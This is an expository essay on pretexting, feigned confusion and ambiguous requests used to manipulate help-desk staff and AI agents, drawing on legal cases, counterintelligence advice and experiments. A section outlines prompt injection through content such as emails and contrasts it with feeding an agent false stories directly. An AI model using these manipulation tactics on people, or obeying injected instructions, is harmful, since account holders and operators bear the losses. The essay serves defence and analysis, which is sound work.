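# Feigned confusion and ambiguous requests as social engineering against human and AI assistants

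## Pretexting and the position of a helpful assistant

Social engineering means getting access, money or information by manipulating whoever controls it instead of breaking the technology. Much of it relies on pretexting, which is using a false story about who is asking or why to obtain help. Two kinds of pretexting depend heavily on the listener's wish to be useful. The person asking may pretend to be confused, so that the listener supplies whatever is missing, or may word a request so that it fits an innocent purpose and a harmful one equally well. People who answer telephones for a living are an obvious target for both, and companies now give AI models the same job.

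Suppose someone calls a company's help desk and claims to be locked out, confused by the password reset page, and unsure which account is the right one. The worker can look up the name, say which account it probably is, and talk the caller through the reset. This is good service if the caller is honest, but the worker cannot tell that from what the caller says, and the same help would let a dishonest caller identify and get into someone else's account.

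A request for access to an account or data involves three parties. The requester asks for help, honestly or not. The assistant is the person or AI model whose job is to help requesters on behalf of an employer or user. The account holder is the person or organisation whose account or data the assistant protects, and may be absent from the conversation. The assistant has a duty to help the requester and a duty to protect the account holder, and these duties coincide when the requester is the account holder. An attacker uses a pretext to convince the assistant that the duties coincide when they do not.

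An honest caller who gets no help will complain at once, but an account holder whose data has gone to a stranger may never find out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, told Congress in *Obtaining Confidential Financial Information by Pretexting* (1998) that such account holders typically have no way of knowing. An assistant who learns from complaints will therefore become more willing to give out information.

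Official definitions have widened with the practice. In the same testimony, the FTC credited private investigators with coining "pretexting" to mean obtaining personal information under false pretenses. Security professionals use the word more broadly. *Social Engineering (security)*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, covers any fabricated identity or scenario used to obtain access or information, such as posing as a support technician or an auditor. This broader sense suits a help desk better, since a caller may want a new password and no information. The definitions in *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, also vary in breadth. Some cover only tricking someone into revealing information, while the one in NIST's current identity guidelines adds unauthorized access and fraud but still describes the target as "an individual".

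### Lying to an AI agent and hiding instructions in what it reads

An AI agent is an AI model that can act through tools, for example by sending email, changing accounts or making payments. Someone can try to misuse an agent in two ways, and the difference matters for the defences.

The better-known way is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material an AI agent reads, to make it do something its user did not ask for. A user might ask an agent to summarise an inbox, and one of the messages might contain instructions to send files elsewhere. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes this as a type of social engineering in which a third party misleads the model through content that enters the conversation. In this account, the user is honest and is usually the victim.

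The other way is to tell the agent a false story directly, through the normal channel for requests, as the caller does with the help desk. Some of the protections OpenAI lists are much weaker against this. The company trains its models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions, but a support agent's job is to take requests from strangers. OpenAI also often designs agents to ask for confirmation before an important action such as a purchase, but if the agent asks the lying requester, the requester will say yes. Other measures on the list, such as limiting the data an agent can reach, help in both situations.

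Injections and pretexts are not always easy to tell apart. An agent that answers a support mailbox, for example, reads each email both as material and as a request. They can usefully be distinguished by what the text relies on: an injection tries to take over the agent's instructions, while a pretext gives the agent false reasons to carry them out for the wrong person. An agent that resists every injection can still hand an account to a stranger with a convincing story, believing that it is doing what its operator wanted.

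### How pretexting became a federal crime

Most public documentation of pretexting concerns bank and telephone records, and one of the fullest accounts comes from James Rapp, who sold them. Rapp ran Touch Tone Information, a Colorado business that obtained private records for lawyers, private investigators, bail bondsmen and news organisations. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing record *Internet Data Brokers* (2006), Rapp said the firm billed more than $1 million a year from 1995 to 1998 and had over 20 staff on site and more than 1,500 clients at its peak. He taught employees to impersonate people in a way that made the listener feel sympathy or pressure. Rapp testified that the service representative "truly wants to help", at least most of the time, and that he used this to his advantage. He had an interest in making the work sound skilled and harmless, but his testimony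 on this point was against himself, and it fits what the FTC alleged.

The FTC sued Touch Tone on April 21, 1999, in what the agency called the first federal action against an information broker for such practices. Its *Complaint for Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (1999) alleges that Touch Tone's callers falsely told banks that they were the account holder and wanted the information for the account holder's benefit. According to the FTC's announcement of the suit, the caller often gave the account holder's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, and then lied about the circumstances, for instance by claiming to have forgotten a checkbook. The forgotten checkbook is a small piece of feigned confusion, and the bank's check tested only knowledge that a stranger could acquire.

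The commissioners split 3–1 over whether existing law covered this. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Orson Swindle, dissenting, doubted that the facts met the agency's settled test for deception. He also objected that the FTC had never treated the disclosure of financial information, without further harm, as a substantial injury. The majority replied that a lie to the bank was likely to injure both the bank and the account holder. The case ended in June 2000 with a settlement that barred the practices and imposed a $200,000 judgment, which the FTC suspended. Colorado separately prosecuted Rapp for racketeering, according to JURIST's *Congressional panel vows crackdown on data brokers after hearing* (2006).

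Congress had acted by the time of the settlement. In 1998 the FTC had complained that its existing powers deterred too little. A court could make a pretexter give up the fees, typically a few hundred dollars a transaction, while a bill then before the House would have allowed criminal sanctions and civil penalties of up to $11,000 per violation. That bill did not become law, but the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of November 12, 1999 also made the conduct a crime. Its provisions, now in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, forbid anyone to obtain or try to obtain another person's customer information from a financial institution by making a false statement to the institution's staff or to the customer, or by knowingly supplying a forged or fraudulent document. They also forbid asking someone else to obtain the information while knowing that they will use these methods. The maximum sentence is five years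 in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The law makes an exception for banks testing their own security, so a bank may have someone try a false story on its own clerks.

Enforcement began in 2001, when FTC staff looked through more than 1,000 websites and 500 print advertisements and found about 200 firms offering to obtain and sell people's financial details, according to the FTC's *Phone Records for Sale* (2006). The FTC sent the firms warnings and then sued three brokers, who had charged between $100 and $600 a search. To catch them, the FTC used a pretext of its own. Cooperating banks set up dummy accounts, and an investigator posed as a woman who wanted to know her fiancé's balance. The brokers, or people they hired, then called the bank pretending to be the fiancé.

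The 1999 law protected only customers of financial institutions, and a trade in telephone records grew up outside it. The FTC could still sue under Section 5, as it told Congress in February 2006, but could not normally seek civil penalties for a first violation. The gap became famous that autumn because of Hewlett-Packard, a computer maker that had been trying since 2005 to find out which of its directors was talking to the press. Hewlett-Packard's *Form 8-K* (2006), filed with the US securities regulator on September 6, disclosed that investigators working for the company had in some cases used pretexting to get phone records. It also reported outside counsel's advice that the practice at the time was "not generally unlawful (except with respect to financial institutions)".

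The U.S. Attorney's Office for Northern California traced the work from Hewlett-Packard to a security consultancy in Boston, then to Action Research Group in Florida, and finally to a contractor, Bryan Wagner. U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner, Employee And Contractor Of Private Investigative Firm Sentenced* (2012) counts at least fourteen people targeted in the Hewlett-Packard investigation, plus nineteen others. The contractors convinced the phone companies by giving all or part of the subscriber's Social Security number. Wagner also admitted setting up an online account in the name of a *Wall Street Journal* reporter and using the reporter's number to get at the records. In that case he got the false identity past a website without having to talk to anyone.

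At a 2006 hearing, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), Representative Jan Schakowsky read out an exchange in which Hewlett-Packard's director of ethics asked whether the method was above board. The investigations manager answered that it was, but on the edge, and the director replied that he should not have asked. The committee's chairman, Joe Barton, defined pretexting as "pretending to be somebody you are not to get something you probably shouldn't have". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2006) reported that Hewlett-Packard agreed in December to a $14.5 million settlement with California. Action Research Group had grossed between $20,000 and $30,000 from pretexting.

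The committee's phone-records bill had stalled in May, but the House had already passed another, which the Senate passed on December 8. The *Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act of 2006* became law on January 12, 2007, the day Wagner pleaded guilty. It makes it a crime to obtain confidential phone records by making false statements to a phone company's employees or customers, providing false documents, or accessing accounts over the Internet without authorization. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, with up to five more in aggravated cases or where the offender knows that the records may be used in a violent crime. The act also covers people who sell or buy such records, including buyers who had reason to know that the records were obtained by fraud. It can therefore apply to cases like Hewlett-Packard's, in which several contracts separated the client from the person who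 lied.

### The problem that remains for the assistant

Both statutes punish the person who tells the story, but they do little to help the assistant decide, during the call, whether it is true. In 1999, Congress also directed regulators to make sure that financial institutions have "policies, procedures, and controls" to deter and detect pretexting, according to the U.S. Code, but it left the choice of controls to others.

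The testimony of Adam Yuzuk, a Cingular Wireless customer whose phone records ended up with his opponents in a lawsuit, shows how badly that choice can go. Yuzuk told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that strangers got into his account again after he had put a password on it and had it flagged. The company suggested that he might have revealed the password, which he denied. When he tried to report the problem, front-line staff told him they could not pass him to anyone more senior, though by his account staff at the same level could give his records away. This is one customer's account of one company, but it describes two safeguards failing together. Verification, which means checking a requester's claim against evidence the requester does not control, had not stopped the impostor, and the real customer had no access to escalation, which means passing a decision to someone with more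 authority or information.

AI agents are now in the same position between requester and account holder, which raises two questions. The first is why confusion and ambiguity work so well on a helpful assistant. Rapp's partial answer is that the caller exploits the listener's kindness, but this does not explain why a muddled caller should get further than a fluent one, or why a model trained to be helpful should share the weakness of a tired clerk. The second is which human safeguards, especially verification and escalation, also work for AI agents. A bank can tell a clerk to hang up and call the number on file, or to fetch a supervisor. An AI agent can do the equivalent only if its operator has given it a separate channel for verifying requests and a person to escalate to.

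## Feigned confusion as a form of deception

Feigned confusion means pretending not to know or understand something so that the target supplies it. Sometimes the requester really does lack the information and lies only about why. A caller who claims to have forgotten which email address is on an account may never have known it, because the account belongs to someone else. In other cases the requester knows far more than they let on, like a specialist who poses as a beginner at a trade fair so that a competitor's engineer will explain a design from the start.

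A definition that fits both cases has three parts. The requester shows a lack of knowledge or understanding that is feigned or has a different cause from the one displayed. The requester wants the assistant to take it as sincere. The purpose is to obtain something the assistant would otherwise withhold, such as a fact, an action or an exception to a rule. Purpose matters because people also pretend not to understand for other reasons. For example, beSpacific's *Dismissive Incomprehension* summarises a philosophical paper about speakers who profess not to understand someone in order to damage that person's standing, rather than to get help.

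Honest confusion can sound exactly like feigned confusion, so the definition is little help in spotting a deceiver during a call. But the assistant rarely needs to know whether a caller is truly confused. The assistant has to establish whether the caller is entitled to the account, because someone who sincerely mistakes another person's account for their own should not get into it either.

Feigned confusion often occurs together with claimed authority or false identity. In claimed authority, the requester pretends to hold a position that gives them a right to an answer, such as auditor or senior executive. The assistant may feel pressure to defer to the position, but can ask for proof of it. A requester who feigns confusion claims no special right and instead appeals for help from a weaker position. In false identity, the requester lies about who they are. Touch Tone's callers combined false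 identity with feigned confusion when they posed as account holders who had forgotten a checkbook, but either can occur without the other, as when a genuine colleague pretends not to understand.

An assistant can check the claim in a plain false statement, but feigned confusion may assert very little, because hesitation, a wrong term or a question can be enough to mislead the assistant. *Insincere Questions* points out that most definitions of lying cover only assertions, although a question can also lead the listener to a belief that the speaker does not hold. A supervisor who reads the transcript of a call that relied on feigned confusion may find few sentences that count as lies.

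### Three hard cases

A real customer who knows how to reset a password may act helpless because helpless callers get someone to do it for them. If the company would do this for anyone who asked, the act saves the customer effort but gains nothing the company would have withheld. If the customer uses it to get past the security questions, it is feigned confusion in the full sense, even though the account is the customer's own. Nobody loses anything that day, but other account holders may lose later because the worker has skipped a check once more without any bad result.

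An employee might ask a colleague to release a payment while pretending not to know that it needs a second signature, hoping the colleague will make an exception. The employee's name, job and even the invoice may be genuine, so checking their identity would not reveal the deception. An employee who breaks the rule alone and claims ignorance only after being caught is making a false excuse, because the claim did not lead anyone to provide anything.

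Journalists who play naive are harder to classify. An interviewer who asks an expert to explain something in simple terms deceives nobody, because both know the explanation is for the audience. A journalist who already has the internal documents but acts ignorant so that an official will talk freely does meet the definition. Many people would defend this, as they might defend the FTC investigator who used a pretext to catch information brokers. The definition does not determine when using the method is wrong.

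### Advice from counterintelligence agencies

US counterintelligence agencies describe feigned confusion in leaflets for people whose work might interest a foreign government or a competitor. They treat it as a form of elicitation, which means drawing out information through seemingly ordinary conversation so that the target does not notice being questioned.

The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* lists 21 techniques, including feigned ignorance, which exploits a person's "tendency to educate", and the deliberate false statement, in which the elicitor says something wrong in the hope that the listener will correct it. A false statement that passes for an honest misunderstanding is also feigned confusion. The FBI also lists natural tendencies that an elicitor may exploit. Several resemble the requirements of a help desk job, such as a desire to be polite and helpful even to strangers, a desire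 to appear well informed, and a habit of correcting others. People also underestimate the value of information when they do not know how else someone could use it.

Expertise does not protect people from feigned confusion and may make them more vulnerable to it. *Elicitation*, a pamphlet from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at US defence contractors, notes that elicitors often feign ignorance in academia, where it puts the target in the familiar role of teacher. False statements work particularly well on someone who knows the field. The DCSA also warns about invitations to review a paper. Most are harmless, but some are attempts to get the reviewer to correct the paper using sensitive knowledge.

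An older pamphlet, the Defense Security Service's *Elicitation and Recruitment*, adds that an elicitor can easily deny wrongdoing, and the FBI likewise calls elicitation "deniable". Someone who asks a naive question at a conference has done nothing visibly improper. The Defense Security Service therefore asks contractors' staff to report any suspicious conversation and let security specialists judge it, so employees do not have to prove deception first. It also advises targets to feign ignorance themselves and ask what the elicitor knows. The elicitor must then supply information or give up. The FBI's suggestions include saying that one does not know and asking why the person wants to know.

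The agencies give no figures for how often elicitors feign ignorance or how well it works, so their lists are best read as professional experience. Their advice to change the subject or answer vaguely also suits a conference guest better than a help-desk worker, whose job is to answer questions and who cannot deflect them all day. If the worker asks why the information is needed, a requester who has prepared a pretext will have a reason ready.

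### What confusion does for the deceiver

The tendencies on the FBI's list suggest why a caller who sounds confused may get further than a fluent one. The advantages build up during the call.

Feigned confusion initially makes an attacker seem less threatening. People imagine intruders as competent, so they are less likely to suspect a caller who cannot find the password page. The FBI gives the example of a person at a public function who sees no harm in answering a stranger's questions about work because the stranger seems not to know where the person is employed. The stranger may in fact know exactly who the person is. This effect adds to people's general tendency to believe what others say, which psychologists call the truth default.

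Feigned confusion prompts the assistant to fill in missing details. Most workers asked directly for the email address on an account would consider whether they should give it out. If the caller claims to be unsure which address they used, the worker may suggest one, and will probably feel that they are solving a problem rather than disclosing a record. A wrong guess by the caller can also reveal the address, because the worker corrects it. The caller can later use the detail as evidence of identity with another worker.

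An impostor who sounds confused from the start of a call has an excuse for failing a security question. A wrong answer is useful evidence only if impostors give wrong answers much more often than honest callers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one caller in a hundred is an impostor, that impostors fail the question 60% of the time, and that honest callers who sound sure of themselves fail it 5% of the time. A failure is then twelve times as likely from an impostor, and it raises the probability that the caller is an impostor from 1% to about 11%. Now suppose that honest callers who sound confused fail half the time. A failure from a confused caller is then only 1.2 times as likely from an impostor, and it raises the probability to only about 1.2%, which makes it almost useless as a warning.

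The calculation assumes that impostors are equally common among confused and confident callers. If impostors prefer to sound confused, the worker should start from a figure higher than 1%, but nobody on a help desk is likely to know how much higher. Treating confusion itself as suspicious would also lead to over-refusal, the refusal of honest requests because they resemble dishonest ones, and would most affect the people who most need help.

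Even a failed call can reveal a company's security procedure. A caller who seems not to understand why they cannot get in will often learn which checks the company uses, what happens if someone cannot pass them, and who can make an exception. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, and a worker who refused to give any would be bad at the job. The Defense Security Service warns that elicitors collect small pieces of information over a long period, and that the combination can be sensitive even when no single piece is. Similarly, a caller who learns the procedure on one call can prepare for it before the next.

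Confusion also makes strictness feel unkind, because workers feel they are punishing a flustered, apologetic caller when they would feel they were only applying a rule to a brisk, confident one. The DCSA lists a tendency to show empathy among the human factors that make elicitation possible, and James Rapp's callers also exploited it. The worker's discomfort grows with each further question, so the longer the call goes on, the harder it becomes to insist on the check that would settle the matter.

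If the worker becomes suspicious, the caller can pretend to understand, thank them and hang up. The call then looks like one from someone who was really confused, so the worker may see nothing to report. A caller who falsely claims to be an executive risks exposure when the worker checks with the executive's office.

The tactic has drawbacks too. It takes time, and the caller cannot suddenly show detailed knowledge without spoiling the act. It also depends on a listener who is free to improvise. If the worker cannot see the account, or cannot change anything until the caller passes a fixed check, the worker's sympathy does little to help the caller.

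### Experiments with interviewers who seem to know everything

The best-developed experiments on elicitation test almost the opposite of feigned confusion. They try to reproduce the methods of Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War who used friendly conversation to get prisoners to reveal the information he wanted without knowing it, according to *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique* (Luke, 2020). The core of the technique is what *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information* (May and Granhag, 2016) calls the "illusion of knowing it all". The interviewer begins by recounting what is already known, so that the source overestimates how much more the interviewer knows. The interviewer then asks few questions, makes claims for the source to confirm or deny, and treats anything new as familiar or unimportant. Sources who see no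 point in hiding what they think the interviewer already knows may then reveal something new.

In most of the experiments, volunteers play informants who know about a planned terrorist attack. They need help from the police but have reasons to protect the group planning it, so they must reveal neither too little nor too much. An interviewer uses either Scharff's tactics or the "direct approach", an ordinary mixture of open and specific questions. The volunteers then estimate how much new information they gave, and the researchers compare that estimate with the actual amount.

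*Eliciting human intelligence* (Oleszkiewicz, 2016) describes three such experiments. In the first, 60 volunteers took part by telephone. In the second, 119 met the interviewer face to face and were free to lie. The third, with 200 volunteers, varied how willing and how able the sources were to provide information. Scharff's tactics drew out more new information in the first experiment and, overall, in the third, where the advantage was greatest with less cooperative sources. In the second, whether they did so depended on the version of the technique. In all three, sources who faced Scharff's tactics underestimated how much new information they had given.

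Other results are less favourable. *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects* (May, 2017) reports that the first published test found no advantage in the amount of new information, which the researchers blamed on disorganised use of the tactics. In May's own experiment with 93 volunteers, two versions of the technique both drew out more new information than direct questioning did. The sources held 24 facts, 12 of which the interviewer already knew. In *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, 180 volunteers worked in groups of three and then faced an interviewer individually, and the two approaches produced equal amounts of new information. Sources who faced Scharff's tactics still underestimated their own contribution, while those who answered direct questions overestimated theirs. Luke concludes from the combined data that the technique elicits more new information and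 makes people underestimate what they have revealed, but he also wants measures that correspond better to practical outcomes.

For a help desk, the most important finding is that people underestimate how much they have disclosed. If they lose track when nobody seems to be questioning them, a worker who helped a confused caller may honestly report that nothing sensitive came up. A company that relied on staff to notice and report such calls would miss many of them. This is an inference from role-playing volunteers, but it agrees with the agencies' warning that targets may never realise what happened.

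The experiments also cast some doubt on how well deliberate false statements work. *On Eliciting Intelligence from Human Sources* (Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman, 2014) reports an experiment with 119 volunteers in which one interviewer protocol used only correct claims and another mixed correct and incorrect ones. The correct claims drew out more new information than either the mixture or direct questions. *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique*, with 90 volunteers, tested correct and incorrect claims separately. Both beat direct questioning, but May notes that correct claims did more to make sources overestimate the interviewer's knowledge and to hide what the interviewer was after. One plausible reason is that a wrong claim exposes a gap in the interviewer's knowledge, which would spoil Scharff's illusion but wouldn't hurt someone who is pretending to be ignorant anyway.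 The sources in these experiments were also trying to hold something back, while a help-desk worker has good reason to correct a mistaken caller.

May and Granhag ran two further experiments, each with 60 volunteers, on how the interviewer should introduce the pose. Some interviewers announced that they already knew most of the important information before presenting what they had, while others presented it without an announcement. The volunteers thought the interviewers who made no announcement knew more, and searched less actively for gaps in their knowledge. The researchers had predicted this because they expected an explicit claim to put people on the alert and prompt them to test it. If the same holds for ignorance, a caller who only fumbles will meet less scrutiny than one who announces that they are hopeless with computers. However, nobody in these experiments pretended to be ignorant,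 so they support the general idea that indirect approaches escape notice but don't show how well feigned confusion works.

### Experiments that confuse the target

A separate group of studies does involve confusion, but the requester causes it in the target. In *A disrupt-then-reframe technique of social influence*, Davis and Knowles (1999) sold note cards door to door for a local charity. They assumed that most residents wanted both to help and to keep their money. Some sellers gave the price as 300 pennies instead of in dollars (the disruption) and immediately added that it was a bargain (the reframing). The odd price was supposed to interrupt residents' resistance briefly, so that the reason to buy could persuade them.

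Confusing customers and then giving them a reason to buy increased sales across four studies. The second and third studies showed that both parts were needed, in that order. In the fourth, each seller knew only one of the scripts, which made it less likely that sellers' expectations had produced the result.

Later researchers tested the technique beyond door-to-door requests. Fennis, Das and Pruyn, in *If you can't dazzle them with brilliance, baffle them with nonsense*, reported three more experiments and argued that the effect generalises across situations. *Disrupt-Then-Reframe is in the Air* (2015) tested the technique in France, after earlier successes in the United States, the Netherlands and Poland, and again found support for combining disruption with reframing. By then the technique was also known outside academia, and a blog post titled *The Single Most Effective Method for Influencing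 People Fast* called it a cheap but very effective trick.

*Replicating the Pique Technique of Compliance-Gaining* (Feeley, Dietrich and Musone, 2014) reports a smaller set of field studies with less encouraging results. Students asked passers-by for charitable donations of about three dollars. In one study, with 28 requests of each kind, 25% gave after the disruption alone, the same share as after a plain request. In another, with 169 people leaving events at a university arts centre, 31.4% gave after a disruption and reframing, against 16.3% after a plain request. With only about forty people per condition, this difference was not statistically significant, so the result is compatible with a substantial effect and with none. Feeley and colleagues also acknowledged that their wording, which restated the pennies as dollars, may not have clearly separated the disruption from the reframing.

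In the first of their three studies, 54% of the people who replied with a question or comment went on to donate, compared with 7% of those who said nothing or simply refused. Unusual requests did not produce more replies, and it is unclear whether replying made people more likely to donate or generous people were more likely to reply. Passers-by can walk on, but a help-desk worker has to reply to every caller, so an attacker starts with a conversation, which the fundraisers got from only a minority of people.

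Disrupt-then-reframe is only indirect evidence about feigned confusion, because it confuses the target rather than having the requester act confused. A caller's muddled request might conceivably confuse the worker too, leaving them so unsure what the caller needs that they welcome any simple way to finish the call. But giving three dollars to charity is also a small, legitimate favour that costs only the giver, while a worker who resets a password for an impostor puts someone else's account at risk.

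A direct test would have callers make the same unauthorised request to the same kind of worker, half sounding fluent and half confused, and count how often each group succeeded. It would also need genuine customers in both groups, to measure how many confused but honest people a stricter worker would turn away.

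## Ambiguous requests and the decision whether to help

A person who makes an ambiguous request can sound competent and say nothing false, unlike someone who feigns confusion, because the same words fit both an innocent purpose and a harmful one. For example, someone who asks a payroll office which bank account an employee's salary goes to may be the employee checking that a recent change went through, or a thief who wants to redirect the money.

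### Who is asking, what they want, and why

A request can be unclear about who is asking, what they want, or why they want it. Even a single sentence can be unclear about all three, and the assistant needs different information to resolve each.

The payroll question is ambiguous mainly because the clerk doesn't know who is calling. If the caller is the employee, the clerk can answer without asking for a reason. The clerk can therefore decide whether to answer based on evidence of the caller's identity, though some kinds of evidence are much better than others.

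The content of a request for "access to the project folder" is ambiguous if it doesn't show which folder the person means, or whether they want to read files or change them. An honest requester can usually clarify this in a sentence, but a dishonest one may prefer to stay vague because a busy assistant may grant the broader access to avoid a second request.

Purpose is the hardest to establish. Suppose a salesperson whose identity is certain asks for the full customer list. Salespeople need such lists for their work, but some take them when they leave for a competitor. No record shows which purpose the salesperson has, and the salesperson can easily claim an innocent one.

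Organisations often avoid judging the purpose of a request by deciding in advance who is entitled to make it. An account holder may look at the account for any reason, so the bank checks only who is calling. This does not work for general knowledge, such as how a type of fraud operates, because nobody in particular is entitled to it. AI models get many such requests, which researchers call dual-use. Whether to help then depends on the likely purpose and on how much harm the answer could do.

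Research on AI models sometimes combines these kinds of ambiguity. The annotator instructions in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to models' safety restrictions, count a request as ambiguous if it could reasonably be read as benign or malicious, and they include requests that are merely vague. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) isolated purpose more strictly in *OpenSafeIntent*. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and tried to keep the versions equally specific and complex, so if a model treats them differently, the apparent purpose is the likely reason.

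### Why listeners read unclear requests charitably

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people understand more than a speaker says. In his view, listeners normally assume that a speaker is following a cooperative principle by contributing what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Speakers are also expected to follow more specific maxims: give enough information but not too much, and be truthful, relevant and clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* repeats his example of a driver who is low on petrol and is told there is a station around the corner. Nobody has said the station is open, but the remark would be irrelevant if it were closed, so the driver infers it is open.

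Help-desk workers routinely make such inferences. When a caller says "it's the email thing again" without asking for anything, the worker assumes the remark is relevant, looks for a reading that makes it so, and concludes that the caller cannot log in to their own mailbox. An impostor who makes the same remark benefits from the same inference, because the worker supplies the innocent explanation and the impostor never has to claim that the mailbox is theirs.

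The impostor can also take back an implied claim. Grice noted that a speaker can cancel an implied meaning without contradiction. For instance, someone who mentions a nearby petrol station can add that it may be closed. A caller who implied that the mailbox was their own can say, if challenged, that they were calling on behalf of a colleague.

Grice's word "cooperative" can mislead here. Davies (2000) argues that rationality is the central idea in Grice's work, and that linguists misuse the term when they read it as everyday cooperation. A person can follow the maxims while making a threat. Grice's theory therefore explains why the worker finds the most sensible reading of an unclear request, but not why the worker then grants it. Explaining that also requires the helpfulness norm, the social or trained expectation that one helps a person who asks unless there is a reason not to.

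An unclear request is a weak reason to distrust the person making it. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared conversations in 12 languages from 8 language families and found that all of them share a system in which the listener signals that a message was unclear and the speaker repairs it. People use this system often. Honest speakers are often unclear, so a worker who treated vagueness as a warning sign would distrust a large share of ordinary callers.

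### Why a failed attempt costs so little

Grice's account assumes that speaker and listener share a goal. Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), ask why people hint when the listener may be an opponent. In their main example, a driver who has run a red light considers bribing a police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. If the driver says nothing, he or she gets a ticket. If the driver openly offers money, a corrupt officer takes it and an honest one arrests the driver. If the driver hints, a corrupt officer takes the money, while an honest one writes the ticket because he or she could not prove attempted bribery in court.

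Suppose a ticket costs the driver 100, a bribe 50 and an arrest 5,000, and nine in ten officers are honest. Staying silent costs the driver 100. On average, an open offer costs 4,505 and a hint costs 95. In the model, an open offer costs less than staying silent only if the share of honest officers is below (ticket − bribe)/(arrest − bribe), which is about 1% here. A hint costs less than staying silent if any officers are corrupt.

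This result holds only if honest officers wait for more explicit words before acting than corrupt officers do. If both kinds were equally likely to react to a given remark, and that likelihood rose in proportion to how direct the remark was, hinting would never be the best choice. Pinker and colleagues expect the difference because some drivers make the same remarks innocently, and the risk of a false arrest complaint from one of them may deter an officer from arresting a guilty driver who hints. Similarly, real customers who make vague requests make it riskier for a help desk worker to accuse a vague caller, especially if the company disciplines staff for offending customers.

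A caller who makes an ambiguous request to a help desk has an advantage over a driver who hints at a bribe, because the request works on an honest worker who takes the innocent reading. The driver's hint works only if the officer understands it and is willing to break the law. A suspicious help desk worker usually refuses politely, and the caller can try again. Lee and Pinker say in *Rationales for Indirect Speech* that speakers want deniability when they are unsure whether the listener is cooperative or antagonistic. The caller is in this position because they do not know which worker will answer the phone.

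A speaker can also approach a request gradually. Pinker and colleagues imagine the driver starting with a remark about the weather, then apologizing, then suggesting that the matter be settled on the spot, while watching the officer's reaction at each step. Similarly, a caller can begin with a question anybody might ask and request more only if the worker cooperates.

A speaker can sometimes still deny a hint after the listener has guessed what it means. Pinker and colleagues suggest that people treat an explicit statement as certain and even an obvious hint as slightly less than certain, so the speaker still gets the benefit of the doubt. However, the later paper *Communication and deniability* points out that some denials are far more credible than others, so a caller who has hinted too plainly may no longer be able to deny it convincingly. But bad intent is very easy to deny when many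 honest customers make the same request in the same words.

### When to help without a check

An assistant that cannot tell honest requesters from dishonest ones can still consider how likely dishonesty is and how much harm it would do. Let q be the probability that the requester is dishonest, B the benefit of helping an honest requester, and L the loss from helping a dishonest one. If refusing counts as zero, helping without a check is worth (1 − q)B − qL on average, so it is better than refusing when q is below B/(B + L). L should include the account holder's loss as well as the company's.

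In this invented example, fraudsters are rarer than in the earlier one about security questions. One caller in 1,000 is a fraudster, and 60% of fraudsters sound confused, compared with 20% of honest callers. Among 100,000 callers, 60 fraudsters and 19,980 honest people sound confused, so q for a confused caller is 60 in 20,040, or about 0.3%. That is three times the rate among all callers, but about 997 of every 1,000 confused callers are honest.

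Whether a worker should help a confused caller depends on the stakes. In this example, the benefit of helping a genuine caller, B, is 50. If the caller wants to change where a large payment goes, the loss from helping a fraudster, L, might be 100,000, and the worker should help without checking only if the chance of fraud is below 0.05%. The chance that a confused caller is a fraudster is about 0.3%, so the worker should not help without checking. If L is only 1,000, the threshold is 4.8%, and the worker should help.

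The worker may also be able to check first. Suppose a check costs 5 per caller, and 95% of honest callers and 5% of fraudsters pass it. Honest callers who fail get no help, so the check also costs some of the benefit. The average values per confused caller are then:

| | If a fraudster causes a loss of 100,000 | If a fraudster causes a loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Help without a check | −250 | +47 |
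| Check, then help those who pass | +27 | +42 |

At high stakes, the check makes it worthwhile to grant a request that the worker would otherwise have to refuse. It prevents a loss of only about 3 per caller at low stakes, while the effort and wrongly rejected customers add a loss of about 7.5.

Doctors face a similar choice between doing nothing, testing and treating. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. The order is reversed for an assistant, because q measures the reason not to act. The assistant should help when q is low, check when it is in the middle, and refuse when it is high. With the invented numbers, checking is best when q is between about 0.008%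 and 0.84% at high stakes, and between about 0.8% and 44% at low stakes.

These ranges matter because nobody on a help desk knows q precisely. At high stakes, the estimate of 0.3% could be almost three times too low or nearly forty times too high, and checking would still be the best choice. A company can therefore set a sensible policy for a type of request without knowing accurately how many callers are lying, as long as it has a reasonable idea of the stakes.

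*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, recommends similar reasoning. It acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what people say about themselves or their intentions. It suggests imagining that 1,000 different users had sent the same message and asking what response would be best for all of them, since Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could use them to cause harm. Under the rule, this requires L to be about a million times B. Claude may do other tasks even if most senders mean harm, which makes sense when B is larger than L. The document also warns that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. In the calculation, refusing everyone gives up B for each honest requester.

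### Imitation and repeated attempts

The example assumed that fraudsters sound confused more often than honest callers do. If fraudsters learn this and imitate honest callers perfectly, a confused caller is no more likely to be a fraudster than any other caller, and q falls from 0.3% to 0.1%. There are still as many fraudsters as before, but confusion no longer helps the worker identify them. At high stakes, 0.1% is still twice the threshold. The worker therefore needs to check even when the caller shows no sign of dishonesty, because helping without checking would lose about 50 per caller on average, while checking first would gain about 37.

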